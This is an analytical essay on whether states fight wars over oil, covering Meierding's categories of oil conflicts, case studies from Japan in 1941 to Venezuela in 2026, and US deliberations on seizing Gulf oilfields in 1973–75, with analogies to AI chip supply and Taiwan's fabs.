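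Petro-aggression depends on revenue that goes to the government, not on a deposit in the ground. In many oil states the government owns the oil and collects the money directly. Profits from AI chips go mostly to companies in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, where elected governments depend on taxpayers. A closer parallel would be a government that used AI to police its people or replace soldiers, and so needed less public support to go to war. The oil studies suggest that such a government would be worth watching even if it had plenty of compute.

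Moral hazard could also arise without a deposit, because it requires only that powerful customers cannot do without a supplier. Taiwan might take more risks with China if it believed that the United States had to defend its fabs. This would be dangerous because oil exporters seem to have got away with small disputes against weaker countries, while China is stronger than Taiwan and unlikely to keep a dispute small.

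The market-domination argument may apply best to AI compute. De Soysa and colleagues point out that states unwilling to fight for oil themselves may still fight to stop another state from controlling it. The United States could have the same reason to resist a Chinese takeover of TSMC's fabs, even if it had enough chips at the time.

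## Histories of the wars said to be about oil

Statistics can link oil to conflict, but researchers have to study individual disputes to learn whether leaders fought to get the oil. Emily Meierding, a political scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, examined almost a century of disputes in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020). She concluded that, with one possible exception, no state had started a war mainly to obtain oil. Other scholars accept that such wars are rare but think she defines them too narrowly. They disagree with her about a few cases in which a government feared losing its oil supply or oil income.

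### Sorting the disputes

*The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars* (Meierding, 2020) describes Meierding's study of more than 600 militarized interstate disputes from 1912, by which time oil had become valuable enough to fight over, to 2010. In 180 of them, states fought over territory that contained, or was believed to contain, oil or gas. These range from Turkish jets briefly entering Greek airspace to the two world wars.

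She asked whether the states in each dispute wanted the oil or had other motives, such as regional dominance, domestic politics, national pride or the land's other uses. She also considered how severe the conflict was, and whether oil led to the war itself or only to an attack within a war already under way. This gave her five categories:

| Category | Meaning | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
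| **Classic oil war** | A severe conflict that a state starts mainly to obtain oil | 0 | None |
| **Oil gambit** | A severe conflict in which a state seizes oil for a broader political purpose | 1 | Iraq's invasion of Kuwait |
| **Oil campaign** | An attack to obtain oil during a war that began for other reasons | A few | Japan's invasion of the Dutch East Indies |
| **Oil spat** | A minor conflict, mainly over oil | About 20 | Clashes between Greece and Turkey |
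| **Red herring** | A conflict in oil territory that states fight for other reasons | More than 150 | The Chaco War |

This method avoids the main fault of the Toronto case studies, because Meierding did not choose only disputes in which oil already looked important. But counting disputes gives an incident involving a stray jet the same weight as the Pacific war, so a short list of exceptions could still include some of the worst wars of the century.

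Meierding's main example of a red herring is the Chaco War of 1932–35, which Bolivia and Paraguay fought over a large, dry lowland. Many people blamed the war on rival oil companies. *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* says that the American senator Huey Long, both governments and the Bolivian opposition spread this story because it suited them, and that many of them knew it was false. Long used it to attack Standard Oil. Concern about routes for exporting oil contributed to the war, but Meierding does not think the countries fought to obtain the oil itself.

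### Four obstacles to taking oil

Meierding thinks oil wars are rare because four obstacles make oil not worth seizing. The invasion may wreck the wells and pipelines the attacker wants. Local people may resist the occupation or sabotage the oil industry. Other states may respond with sanctions or force. Finally, foreign oil companies, whose money and skills many producers need, tend not to invest in conquered territory.

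Together, these obstacles can make conquest unprofitable. Suppose an oilfield earns its owner 100 a year. If the invasion destroys 30 per cent of its capacity, it can earn 70. If foreign companies stay away and output then falls by half, it earns 35. Paying 20 for a garrison leaves 15, so the conqueror would lose money if sanctions cost it more than 15 a year.

States fought over gold, spices, salt and iron between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* attributes the contrast with oil partly to timing, since nationalism and norms against conquest had grown stronger by the time oil became valuable. Oil production also needed expensive equipment and a lot of foreign capital. Chip production needs even more of both, so damage from an invasion and the loss of foreign investment should be greater obstacles to seizing a fab than to seizing an oil field. But an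 attacker that only wants to deny chips to a rival would face just one of the four obstacles to seizing a resource, the response of other states.

### Japan in 1940–41

In 1940 Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and produced less than a tenth of what it used. It had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937 and could not continue for long without imported fuel.

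The American government restricted exports to Japan in stages. In July 1940 it limited sales of high-octane aviation fuel, and in September, as Japanese troops moved into northern Indochina, it announced a ban on scrap iron. It let Japan keep buying ordinary oil, partly because President Roosevelt feared that a full embargo would push Japan to attack the oil-rich Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. Japan tried to buy much more oil from the Dutch authorities there, but the talks failed in June 1941.

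In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. He may have meant to allow some oil sales, which the order did not explicitly ban, but officials would not release the money to pay for them. Britain and the Dutch imposed similar freezes, and Japan lost almost all of its oil imports at once.

Japan's oil stocks would last about two years in peacetime, or 18 months in a larger war, by common estimates. Waiting six months would therefore use up a quarter of them and leave enough for only about 13 months of war. Naval planners also expected the American shipbuilding programme to reduce the Japanese fleet's relative strength, from about 70 per cent of the American fleet's in late 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944. Japan was in the position of the declining state in Fearon's argument, for which war now looks better than war later.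 The embargo's effect on Japan's decision to go to war is hard to separate from that of the shipbuilding.

On 6 September, Japan's leaders agreed to prepare for war in case negotiations failed. In November they offered to withdraw from southern Indochina in return for oil, among other terms. The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, replied on 26 November with terms that required Japan to leave China and all of Indochina. Japan decided on war on 1 December and attacked Pearl Harbor and British Malaya within a week. It soon invaded the Dutch East Indies.

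Meierding calls Japan's invasion of the Dutch East Indies an oil campaign. Japan needed the oil for the war it was already fighting in China, and it attacked only after other ways of getting oil had failed. She thinks Japan would not have fought for oil without that war.

*Roundtable 13-4* (Karam, Ashford and colleagues, 2021) brought together several critics of this reading, with replies from Meierding. Colgan argues that the attack should be called more than a campaign, because it brought in new opponents, including the United States, and greatly enlarged the war. The historian Anand Toprani is closer to Meierding. He writes that no historian of imperial Japan would now describe Pearl Harbor as the start of an oil war, because Japan was desperately trying to keep what it had taken in China since 1931.

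Meierding replies that she wants to know why states start wars. If oil leads only to campaigns within existing wars, then governments that want to prevent wars should concentrate on other causes. This is a reasonable basis for her categories, but it makes the American oil embargo on Japan look less dangerous than it was. The United States would have had little reason to stop selling Japan oil if Japan had not been fighting in China, and Japan would have had much less reason to attack in December 1941 if the sales had continued. The attack probably depended on both the war in China and the embargo, and a government considering an embargo on a rival needs to know that it can widen a war.

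Japan could have regained its oil peacefully by accepting the American terms. In October the army minister, Hideki Tojo, who became prime minister a few days later, told the cabinet that giving in would destroy Japan's gains in China and endanger its hold on Manchuria and Korea. Historians who say that Japan had run out of alternatives mean alternatives that its leaders would accept.

### Iraq in 1990 and 2003

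Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, two years after the end of a long war with Iran that had left it heavily in debt. Oil prices had fallen by several dollars since January. Iraq exported about a billion barrels a year, so each dollar off the price cost it about $1 billion a year. It blamed Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates for exceeding their quotas in OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. The two countries also would not cancel Iraq's war debts to them.

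Meierding classifies only one conflict, Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, as an oil gambit. She accepts that Iraq needed money, but not that this was Saddam Hussein's main reason to invade. Using records American forces seized in 2003, she concludes that Saddam had believed since the 1970s that the United States wanted to contain Iraq and remove him, and that by 1990 he thought it was using Kuwait and the Emirates to ruin Iraq's economy. A meeting with the American ambassador, April Glaspie, did not reassure him, and he decided that taking Kuwait was the only way he could survive.

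Colgan sees no reason not to call Iraq's invasion of Kuwait a classic oil war. He argues in Karam and colleagues' roundtable that Saddam strongly wanted Kuwait's oilfields, and that Iraqi troops even entered an oil-rich part of Saudi Arabia in search of more. Meierding replies that the attack on Saudi Arabia was a raid on the town of Khafji, more than forty miles from the nearest Saudi oilfields. Iraq launched the raid twelve days after American-led forces began bombing, because it wanted to draw them into a ground war with heavy American casualties.

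Meierding has the better case on Khafji, but Colgan is more convincing on Kuwait. Saddam's fear of the United States may explain why he wanted Kuwait's oil so badly, but getting the oil could still be a main reason for the invasion. Meierding nearly concedes this when she calls the invasion a "plausible candidate" for a classic oil war. Emma Ashford, another reviewer, suggests simply saying that oil grabs are exceptionally rare, instead of defining them away.

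A shortage of oil did not cause this war. Toprani points out that Iraq wanted more revenue, not more oil, and hoped to reduce the amount on the market. The case therefore gives little support to the idea that states short of a resource will attack those that have it, but it suggests that economic pressure can be dangerous when a leader sees it as part of a plan to overthrow him.

Many people have also called the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 an oil war, which officials in the Bush administration repeatedly denied. Meierding (2026) recalls in *Explaining Trump's Oil Grab* that the occupation authorities left Iraqis in charge of decisions about oil, and that Iraq later passed laws that severely restricted foreign companies, against the administration's wishes. This is good evidence that the United States did not invade to take the oil, but weaker evidence that oil played no part. A government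 may overthrow a hostile leader hoping that the next one will manage the country's oil differently, and Meierding allows that the Bush administration may have tried this.

### Preparing for a wartime shortage

Rosemary Kelanic, a political scientist, gives oil more weight in *Black Gold and Blackmail* (2020). She grants that markets usually make up for lost supplies in peacetime, but in wartime an enemy can cut off imports. A great power without fuel may be unable to defend itself, so she argues that great powers take costly steps beforehand to secure their supply.

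In Kelanic's theory, how far a great power will go to secure oil depends on its petroleum deficit (how much more oil it uses than it produces) and the threat to its imports. A state that is only slightly vulnerable aims for self-sufficiency by drilling more or building up stocks. A more vulnerable state seeks indirect control, for instance by arming friendly producers or overthrowing hostile governments. The most vulnerable states seek direct control by conquering territory that has oil. Toprani objects that Britain and Germany used several of these strategies at once. Kelanic replies that her theory predicts the most extreme step a state is prepared to take, and that the state may continue milder ones at the same time.

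Her cases of direct control include Britain's conquest of Mesopotamia, now Iraq, at the end of the First World War. Meierding agrees that British troops seized Mosul for its oil, but classes this as a campaign in a war that began for other reasons. Ashford thinks the two books differ less than they seem to, because both find that states rarely seize oil and usually do so during a larger war, when they can no longer rely on the market.

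Kelanic probably overstates the role of oil in Japan's surrender. She argues that the Soviet attack of August 1945 mattered because it ended Japan's hopes of trading Manchuria for Soviet oil. Toprani responds that the talks about this trade were unofficial, and that the army and navy, which dominated the government, did not know about them.

Glaser worries that oil could lead to war even if no state tries to seize it. In his access-driven security dilemma, one state builds a navy to protect its tankers, which frightens another. Meierding would probably classify a war that began this way as a red herring, even though the need for oil had contributed to it. She accepts that her four obstacles apply unevenly, if at all, to such routes from oil to war, but wants researchers to treat claims about these routes with the same suspicion. Her results are strong evidence against wars of capture but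 have little bearing on Glaser's argument, which is more relevant if China and the United States build up forces around Taiwan.

### Venezuela in January 2026

A hard test of Meierding's argument came six years after her book. On 3 January 2026, American commandos captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas that killed dozens of people. At a press conference hours later, President Trump said that Venezuela had stolen oil from the United States, that the United States would take it back, and that American companies would invest billions of dollars in Venezuela. He used the word "oil" 20 times, according to Good Authority.

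The United States left Maduro's deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, in charge and controlled oil exports from offshore rather than occupying the oilfields. Trump said the interim leaders had agreed to let the United States market 30–50 million barrels of crude (Seow, AFP, 2026, *US lays out plan for marketing Venezuelan oil after Maduro ouster*). American forces seized two more tankers that week (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Trump Orders Big Oil Into Venezuela*). The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said American control of oil sales would continue "indefinitely" (Gas Outlook, 2026).

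Colgan calls the American operation in Venezuela a return to petro-imperialism, in which those who can use force control oil production and its profits. His earlier example is Iran, where the United States and Britain organised a coup in 1953 after the government nationalised the oil industry. He contrasts this with petro-consumerism, under which governments try to keep oil cheap and markets competitive. The American plan mixed the two. *Oil Power and the Climate Stakes of the U.S. Move in Venezuela* (Hill, 2026) reports that officials hoped to lower the oil price to $50 a barrel, which would please consumers but give oil companies less reason to invest.

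Meierding argues that the administration planned the raid in a way that avoided most of her four obstacles. The raid did not damage the oil industry and left few American targets on the ground. Other governments condemned it, but none was likely to do the United States serious harm in response. She thinks the administration overlooked the fourth obstacle, the difficulty of persuading companies to invest.

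Venezuela was producing less than 1 million barrels a day in January, down from more than 3 million twenty years earlier. Meierding cites an estimate that restoring production to the earlier level would cost about $100 billion over a decade. At $50 each, the first 30–50 million barrels would bring in $1.5–2.5 billion. The United States could therefore gain something immediately from oil Venezuela already had, but a large and lasting gain would require new investment.

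The companies were cautious in January. ConocoPhillips called it premature to speculate about investing, and ExxonMobil's chief executive had pointed out before the raid that Venezuela had expropriated his company twice. An invented example shows why this history matters. Suppose a $1 billion project would earn a company $250 million a year for ten years, or $2.5 billion in all. With a 20 per cent chance each year that the government seizes the project, the company can expect to earn only about $0.9 billion, less than it spent.

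Force could make this problem worse. Venezuela would have to offer companies generous terms to attract them, but many Venezuelans would resent giving foreigners a large share of the revenue, particularly if they thought Washington had dictated the terms. Opponents could easily attack pipelines.

The raid was too brief to reach the 1,000 battle deaths that usually define a war, but it was far more serious than most oil spats. It counts against Meierding's claim in *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars* that countries do not "take the oil", a phrase she borrowed from Trump. She suspects it is an outlier, because the administration also wanted to remove Maduro, put pressure on Cuba, limit immigration and reinforce American dominance in the region. No other target Trump has mentioned would serve so many aims.

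She also acknowledges that her theory assumes leaders understand the costs, which this administration apparently did not. This is a large concession, because if restraint confirms the theory and any attack can be explained as a miscalculation, no case could count against it. The claim that seizing oil isn't profitable is easier to test, but repairs would take about ten years, so output in the first year after the raid is a poor guide to whether the claim is right.

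The operation also showed that a strong state can avoid the burdens of conquest by leaving the local government in place and using its navy to control what the country sells. China might try something similar by blockading Taiwan and demanding a say in who gets Taiwanese chips. This would be harder than controlling oil exports, because fabs need a steady supply of foreign parts and chemicals, which the suppliers could cut off.

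### When governments expect resource wars

*Explaining the Oil Wars Myth*, another chapter of Meierding's book, suggests that people readily believe in oil wars because they know two older stories, one about people fighting over what they need to survive and the other about people fighting to get rich. Meierding traces the first from Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply, to the geographer Friedrich Ratzel, who thought that states must expand as living things do. Such ideas were popular between the world wars but later fell out of favour because of their association with Nazi Germany. They returned with the oil shortages of the 1970s, and in 1981 US secretary of state Alexander Haig announced that the era of the resource war had arrived.

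*Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* warns that such beliefs could become self-fulfilling. Officials who expect others to seize oil will restrict trade to try to secure their own supply first. Other countries then find it harder to buy what they need, relations worsen, and eventually a government may decide it has to use force.

Hoarding can create a shortage even when supply has not fallen. Suppose five countries each need 20 of the 100 units on sale. If three of them buy 30 each to build reserves, the other two have to share the remaining 10, though together they need 40.

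In 1917, Britain and France appeared to be running out of fuel. Toprani argues that this was because the two governments had overstated their needs in order to build up reserves, and Standard Oil had moved tankers to Asia to compete with Shell. Other historians often blame German submarines. The crisis ended when the tankers came back. If Kelanic is right that fear of shortage made Britain want Mesopotamia, then a partly artificial shortage contributed to Britain's conquest of it.

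Meierding's own example is the American military presence in the Persian Gulf, which the United States established to deter attempts to seize oil. She thinks it strengthened Saddam's belief that Washington meant to overthrow him, and so encouraged him to invade Kuwait. This is plausible, although he had held that belief since the 1970s and might have acted on it anyway. Neither example shows a belief in resource wars leading to hoarding, and then to a war that would not otherwise have happened.

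Governments that call compute the new oil may be tempted to stockpile chips and restrict exports, which would make other countries worry more about their own supply. But correcting mistaken beliefs about oil would do little to reassure China's leaders, because the United States has cut them off from some chips.

### A cutoff with no acceptable way out

States can lose their oil supply without going to war. When Iran's new revolutionary government stopped selling it oil in 1979, South Africa made more fuel from coal, used its stockpiles and paid traders extra to get around the embargo. American officials considered seizing Gulf oilfields during the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74 but did not do so.

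*Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* gives three conditions for an oil gambit. Leaders must believe they face a threat to their survival that foreign oil would help them resist. They must also have a neighbour with oil whose army they can defeat, and have tried every other way of getting more oil or money. Japan in 1941 came close to meeting these conditions, except that the oil was overseas.

The third condition is the hardest for a state cut off from compute to meet, because the state could still turn to smuggling, rented computing time or inferior chips. It would also have more time than Japan did, because installed chips keep running, whereas Japan's navy was using up its oil. The danger would be greatest if these alternatives failed, the state's leaders believed that falling behind in AI would leave them open to defeat, and the supplier would restore access only on terms they could not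 accept.

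## Archival evidence on American threats to seize Gulf oilfields

The American government took the idea of seizing Gulf oil more seriously in 1973–75 than it admitted at the time, but it never had a workable plan. American and British government records released since then let us compare what officials said in public with what they told one another.

### The embargo and the first talk of force

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and the United States began flying military supplies to Israel the following week. On 17 October, Arab oil producers agreed to cut output by 5 per cent a month. Saudi Arabia at first rejected a complete embargo on the United States but imposed one on 20 October, after President Nixon proposed $2.2 billion in military aid for Israel. The producers wanted to punish Washington for supporting Israel, according to *Rising Interests in the Persian Gulf*,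 a chapter of the Pentagon's official history. Saudi leaders had also warned for months that they would restrict exports unless there was progress towards an Arab-Israeli settlement. The embargo lasted until March 1974.

Some officials already expected wars over oil. When Nixon ordered a study of energy security in March 1973, a rear admiral wrote on the cover sheet that "all major future wars" would be about energy, and Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put a large tick beside the remark. But the White House first prepared to absorb an embargo. Its *Emergency Oil Contingency Program* (1973), a memorandum of 14 October, set out measures to make up for a loss of 10–12 per cent of the country's oil.

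James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, also wanted a military option. On 29 October he suggested a contingency plan to occupy "crucial states", and put the chance of using it at "maybe 10%" if diplomacy failed. He favoured landing Marines in Abu Dhabi, an oil-rich state with very little government. Moorer called it the least unattractive choice in the Gulf.

Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state and national security adviser, told a colleague on 27 October that Schlesinger was insane. In early November he proposed making a plan to grab some Middle East oil, and a few weeks later he asked whether the United States could overthrow one of the Gulf's rulers just to show that it could. On 21 November he warned at a press conference that if the pressure continued "unreasonably and indefinitely", the United States would have to consider countermeasures.

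The Saudis did not end the embargo in response to the warning. Their oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, promptly replied that Arab producers might cut output by 80 per cent instead of 25, according to Time's *Risky Road of Retaliation*. Their foreign minister told the American ambassador that Kissinger had made the embargo harder to lift, because Israel's supporters would now claim any concession as a victory.

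American forces were not ready to carry out the threat. The Navy had one command ship and two destroyers in the Gulf, mainly for diplomacy. Moorer sent an aircraft carrier towards the Arabian Sea in late October, but the military had no nearby base from which to supply an occupation. When Kissinger asked in January 1974 whether there was a contingency plan for the Middle East, Schlesinger called it "a piss-poor one", and Moorer said the Joint Chiefs had no firm plans yet.

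### What the British thought

Schlesinger spoke more freely to allies than to reporters. The British ambassador, Lord Cromer, visited him on 15 November to defend Britain's Middle East policy. Schlesinger complained that the Europeans had given in to Arab bullying, and told Cromer that "it was no longer obvious to him" that the United States could not use force, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. He also asked why Britain had not completed its Suez operation in 1956. Cromer told London he found the conversation worrying.

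In December the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, wrote a paper on possible American use of force. Britain released it at the start of 2004, and CBS News' *Did Nixon Plot Mideast Invasion?* quoted its judgement that seizing oilfields was "the possibility uppermost in American thinking". The committee expected the Americans to prefer a rapid operation of their own if the ceasefire collapsed or the embargo tightened. According to HeraldNet's *U.S. considered seizing Mideast oil fields*, the likely targets were in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi.

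The paper is weaker evidence than the 2004 headlines implied. The committee cited Schlesinger's warning to Cromer, but Schlesinger had reason to sound fierce because he wanted the Europeans to stop making concessions. Fearon's point that governments exaggerate their resolve applies to dealings with allies as well as enemies. The committee also seems to have overestimated American readiness, since the Joint Chiefs still had no firm plans a month later.

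### Bluff, bargaining or intent

Kissinger and Schlesinger discussed using force against Abu Dhabi in private, which suggests that the threats were not pure bluff, since officials who were only bluffing would have ruled out force among themselves. They returned to the subject in August 1974, five months after the embargo had ended. Both men later insisted that they had meant the threats, Kissinger in his memoirs and Schlesinger in an interview, but those claims deserve less weight because few statesmen would admit to having made an empty threat.

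A decision to attack should have left other traces, such as orders, troops within reach and a plan for running the oilfields, but none of these existed in January 1974. In November, Charles Cooper of the National Security Council staff had advised Kissinger that even economic countermeasures "cannot be ruled out", although the government was not considering any (Cooper, in *Memorandum From Charles A. Cooper of the National Security Council Staff*).

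The threats look most like bargaining, backed by an option that both Kissinger and Schlesinger wanted to develop. Kissinger made his public warning conditional on the embargo continuing, and he made it while trying to arrange peace talks. But bargaining of this kind can still end in war. If Schlesinger's estimate of 10 per cent was about right, we should expect peace at least nine times out of ten, so the peace in 1974 does not show that the risk was negligible.

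### The argument over "strangulation"

The embargo was over by January 1975, but oil prices had quadrupled, and Business Week's interview *Kissinger on Oil, Food, and Trade* brought the idea of using force into public debate. Kissinger rejected political warfare as a way to lower prices, saying that overthrowing the Saudi monarchy, for instance, might bring a Saudi Gaddafi to power. He called using force "a very dangerous course" but would not exclude it if oil producers were strangling the industrial world. President Ford supported him and called "strangulation" the key word (Papers Past, *Ford backs Kissinger*), but neither man proposed using force over price.

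This threshold distinguished high oil prices from a refusal to sell, but it did not specify how severe a cutoff had to be. JTA's *Simon May Be Writing Scenario for Kissinger's View on Force* suggested that Treasury Secretary William Simon had supplied a figure. Simon had written that losing more than 1 million barrels a day would "threaten to impair our national security" and require decisive action. He was probably not talking about war. His wording closely follows a trade law that lets presidents restrict imports, and the Treasury had just completed an investigation of oil under that law.

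Writers outside the government wanted to go further. The political scientist Robert Tucker argued in *Oil: The Issue of American Intervention* (*Commentary*, January 1975) that a state need not exhaust every other remedy before using force if waiting would bring economic chaos. He thought the Soviet Union would stay out because it had less at stake. *Seizing Arab Oil*, published in *Harper's* that March under the pseudonym "Miles Ignotus", also expected the Soviets to stand aside. Some advocates of invasion claimed that Kissinger's threshold had already been met because high prices were strangling the West.

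James Akins, the American ambassador in Saudi Arabia, wrote a furious reply, *War for Oil*. He thought "strangulation" should keep its literal meaning, in which a dying country takes desperate action to save itself, and that high prices came nowhere near this. He cited an estimate that they would reduce the growth in American consumption per person over the 1970s from 30 per cent to 27 or 28. Akins wanted to give the paper as a speech, because many Arabs believed that Washington had inspired the articles. The State Department preferred to keep it confidential, in case a denial made people more suspicious.

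Akins was right that the vague talk did harm. In May 1975 Schlesinger said on television that the United States might use "even military means" to avoid another boycott. Days later, Prince Fahd of Saudi Arabia turned down an invitation to visit Ford, and Kissinger had to send assurances that threatening Arab friends was not American policy.

### Five conditions for seizing an oilfield

Congress asked the Congressional Research Service whether an invasion could work. *Oil Fields as Military Objectives* (1975) listed five tasks the United States would have to complete, all of them necessary: seizing the installations intact, holding them, repairing any damage quickly, running them without their owners, and protecting the shipping.

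The operation would need all five tasks to succeed, so it would be much more likely to fail than any one of them. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of success (an invented figure), the whole operation would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The first problem, and perhaps the worst, was seizing the installations intact. The United States could easily defeat the producers' armies, but it had too few parachute troops to reach every site quickly, and its amphibious forces were too slow. Saboteurs could set fire to wells, but it would make more sense for them to wreck the pumps, power supplies and loading terminals and leave the oil in the ground. Some of the Saudi equipment was the largest in the world and would take a long time to replace.

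The head of Aramco, the company that ran most Saudi fields, predicted that thorough sabotage would stop a quarter of the world's oil exports for at least two years. The Congressional Research Service thought this might be too pessimistic, because nobody had seen preparations for demolition in the Gulf, and planting explosives in advance would be risky for the Gulf governments. Its researchers argued only that American planners could not count on sabotage failing.

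The United States would need two to four divisions to hold the fields, with naval and air support, possibly for years. The main Saudi oil area covered 10,000 square miles, according to the Department of the Navy's *Vulnerability of Oil Field Facilities*. Soldiers would find guerrillas easier to spot in open desert than in Vietnam, but they could hardly watch every pipe. The Navy reports that one explosion on a Saudi pipeline in the early 1970s destroyed 1,000 feet of pipe, which took three months to repair.

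Larger repairs would run into shortages of parts and specialists. The researchers saw a real possibility that Washington would have to draft American civilians to replace local workers who refused to cooperate.

The last task was to ship the oil home. Soviet submarines could attack tankers on almost any route, and the Navy did not have enough escorts to protect them. Iran could also mine the Strait of Hormuz. The Navy was less concerned about the strait in its own paper, arguing that the channel was wide and deep enough for ships to pass even if several tankers sank there. The strait's closure in 2026 makes that view harder to accept.

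The Soviet Union could also intervene on land, but its troops would have to travel about 1,000 miles from the Caucasus through Iran's mountains, and its fighters could not reach most of the oilfields from their own bases. Tucker and Ignotus drew confidence from such obstacles and from the difference in interests. Their critics replied that even a small chance of nuclear war meant that people proposing an invasion should have to offer more proof than people opposing one. The critics' argument is better, because an invasion would have risked millions of American deaths for, at best, a somewhat better oil supply.

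The more countries the seized oil had to supply, the more territory troops would have to occupy. The central Saudi fields could supply all 6.2 million barrels a day that the United States imported. Supplying Japan as well would take a total of 11.6 million barrels a day and also require seizing Kuwait. To supply itself and its European allies, the United States would need all the oil of Saudi Arabia and Kuwait and most of Iran's, and the Europeans would have to occupy fields in Libya and Algeria. Yet the allies had the strongest claim to be facing strangulation, because the United States produced most of its own oil and, in the researchers' view, would survive even a complete OPEC embargo.

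In 1975, the Congressional Research Service concluded that the success of an invasion depended largely on slight damage to the oil installations and on Soviet restraint, and that the United States could guarantee neither. Meierding later included damage, resistance and retaliation among her four obstacles to taking oil. The agreement is useful because the Service was assessing whether a particular invasion would work and had no theory of oil wars to defend.

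### Why the United States held back

The best evidence for why the United States did not attack in 1973 is what officials said at the time and what means they had. They lacked forces, nearby bases and a usable plan, which is enough to explain why they did not attack in the first few months. The 1975 study came too late to have been a reason.

It doesn't explain why the United States made so little effort to remove these obstacles before the embargo ended. The main reasons were probably that the shortage was bearable and diplomacy was working. The White House initially planned for a loss of 10–12 per cent, but some tankers evaded the embargo by sailing straight from the Gulf to American ports with false papers. In November 1973 officials decided not to publish the sources of imported oil, to protect the countries letting it through. By March, Kissinger had negotiated an Israeli-Egyptian disengagement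 agreement, and a similar one with Syria was in prospect.

Public opinion and allies would also have been serious obstacles. The National Interest's *The Time America Almost Invaded OPEC* cites the Watergate scandal, an army in poor shape after Vietnam, and the chance that a long occupation would bring back the draft. In an April 1975 poll, 58 per cent of Americans opposed seizing Arab oilfields and 25 per cent approved. But Kissinger and Schlesinger seem to have spent less time on these objections than on what the military could do. The moral and legal arguments come mostly from Akins and the Congressional Research Service, and neither was deciding whether to attack.

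### From taking oil to guarding it

After the embargo, Washington tried to give Saudi Arabia a stake in the American economy. Saudi oil income rose from $8.5 billion in 1973 to $35 billion in 1974, and American officials encouraged the Saudis to spend it on American weapons and investments, so that a new embargo would hurt them as well. Although the US government had discussed seizing Gulf oil, the Pentagon was soon helping to build up the Saudi army, air force and navy and training them to defend it.

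Two events in 1979 turned this into an open American commitment. The Iranian revolution removed the Shah, whom the United States had relied on to police the Gulf, and in December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In his State of the Union address on 23 January 1980, President Jimmy Carter said that the United States would regard any attempt by an outside force to gain control of the Gulf region as an assault on its vital interests, and would repel it by any means necessary, including military force. This policy became known as the Carter Doctrine.

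The 1975 threat was directed at the owners of the oil if they refused to sell it. Carter instead threatened any foreign power that tried to take the oil from them, which did not address the risk of another embargo. His aim fits Colgan's category of market domination.

Carter had few forces to back his promise. In March 1980 the Pentagon created the Rapid Deployment Joint Task Force, a headquarters that could call on units based in the United States. It stored equipment on ships at Diego Garcia, a British island in the Indian Ocean, and negotiated the use of bases in Oman, Kenya and Somalia. In 1983 the task force became Central Command, which has run American operations in the region ever since.

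President Ronald Reagan extended the promise to threats from inside the region. In October 1981 he said that the United States would not let Saudi Arabia become another Iran, which implied that the United States might protect the monarchy from its own people as well as from the Soviet army. In 1987 the Navy began escorting Kuwaiti tankers through the Gulf during the Iran–Iraq War. The bases and plans that followed from Carter's speech made it much easier to send a large army to Saudi Arabia in 1990.

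Guarding the oilfields was more practical than seizing them because several of the five conditions no longer had to be met. The owners would provide ports and airfields, and their staff would keep running the wells. The difficult road through Iran would slow a Soviet invasion, just as it might have slowed a Soviet response to an American one. But guarding the fields required a military commitment with no obvious end, and it carried the risks Glaser and de Soysa describe, of frightening rivals and emboldening the protected states.

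### A threshold and a guarantee for compute

A government could announce a threshold for using force over compute, as Kissinger did for oil with "strangulation." Strangulation would be hard to claim while existing chips kept working, so the government would probably have to define the danger as military inferiority at some future date. That threshold would be even vaguer than Kissinger's, and the arguments of 1975 suggest that other people would soon stretch it to cover ordinary disadvantages.

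The American restraint of 1973 is only modest evidence that China would not use force over chips. The United States did not attack the countries refusing to sell it oil, even though it was far stronger than they were, as China is stronger than Taiwan. But the United States lost only a small part of its supply for five months and could see a diplomatic solution, whereas China faces open-ended controls on the best chips. China would also have to take into account that the United States protects Taiwan.

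An American guarantee of Taiwan's fabs would be easier to carry out than a seizure, since TSMC's engineers would keep running them. But it would probably reassure China less than the Carter Doctrine reassured other oil importers. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, which the Soviet Union did not do with Saudi Arabia, so Beijing would not accept being called an "outside force". Carter was also protecting oil that Europe, Japan and many other countries could buy. Under export controls, the United States would be defending a supply of advanced chips while barring China from buying the best ones.

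## Supply disruptions as tests of whether markets make force unnecessary

The United States considered seizing Gulf oilfields in the 1970s and then spent decades guarding them. Both approaches assumed that losing Gulf oil would be worse than using force to keep it flowing. In *Protecting "The Prize"* (2010), the political scientists Gholz and Press argue that American policy exaggerates the damage from losing oil, because the market can make up for almost any loss. Each supply disruption partly tests their argument, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 is by far the largest disruption.

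### How a market replaces lost oil

When one producer stops exporting oil, others can use their spare capacity (wells they could run but have left idle). Companies and governments can sell oil from storage, and tankers can take other routes. Higher prices also lead consumers to use less and, over a few years, attract new suppliers. Gholz and Press find such adjustments in every major disruption from 1973 onwards, and think these adjustments require little foresight from governments or companies.

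These buffers help even if they replace only part of the lost supply. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.1, the top of the short-run range that Acemoglu and colleagues cite for oil, losing 5 per cent of supply raises the price by about 67 per cent. If other oil replaces four-fifths of the loss, the price rises by only about 11 per cent. A navy that prevented the disruption would then save consumers only the smaller increase, which may be worth less than the navy costs.

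Gholz and Press concede that a few events could overwhelm the market: one state gaining control of much of the Gulf's oil, turmoil inside Saudi Arabia, and a blockage of the Strait of Hormuz. The analyst Michael Levi doubted that there was enough spare capacity. Gholz replied that OPEC's leaders keep some to stop other members from cheating on their quotas. They can punish a member that exceeds its quota by flooding the market at short notice.

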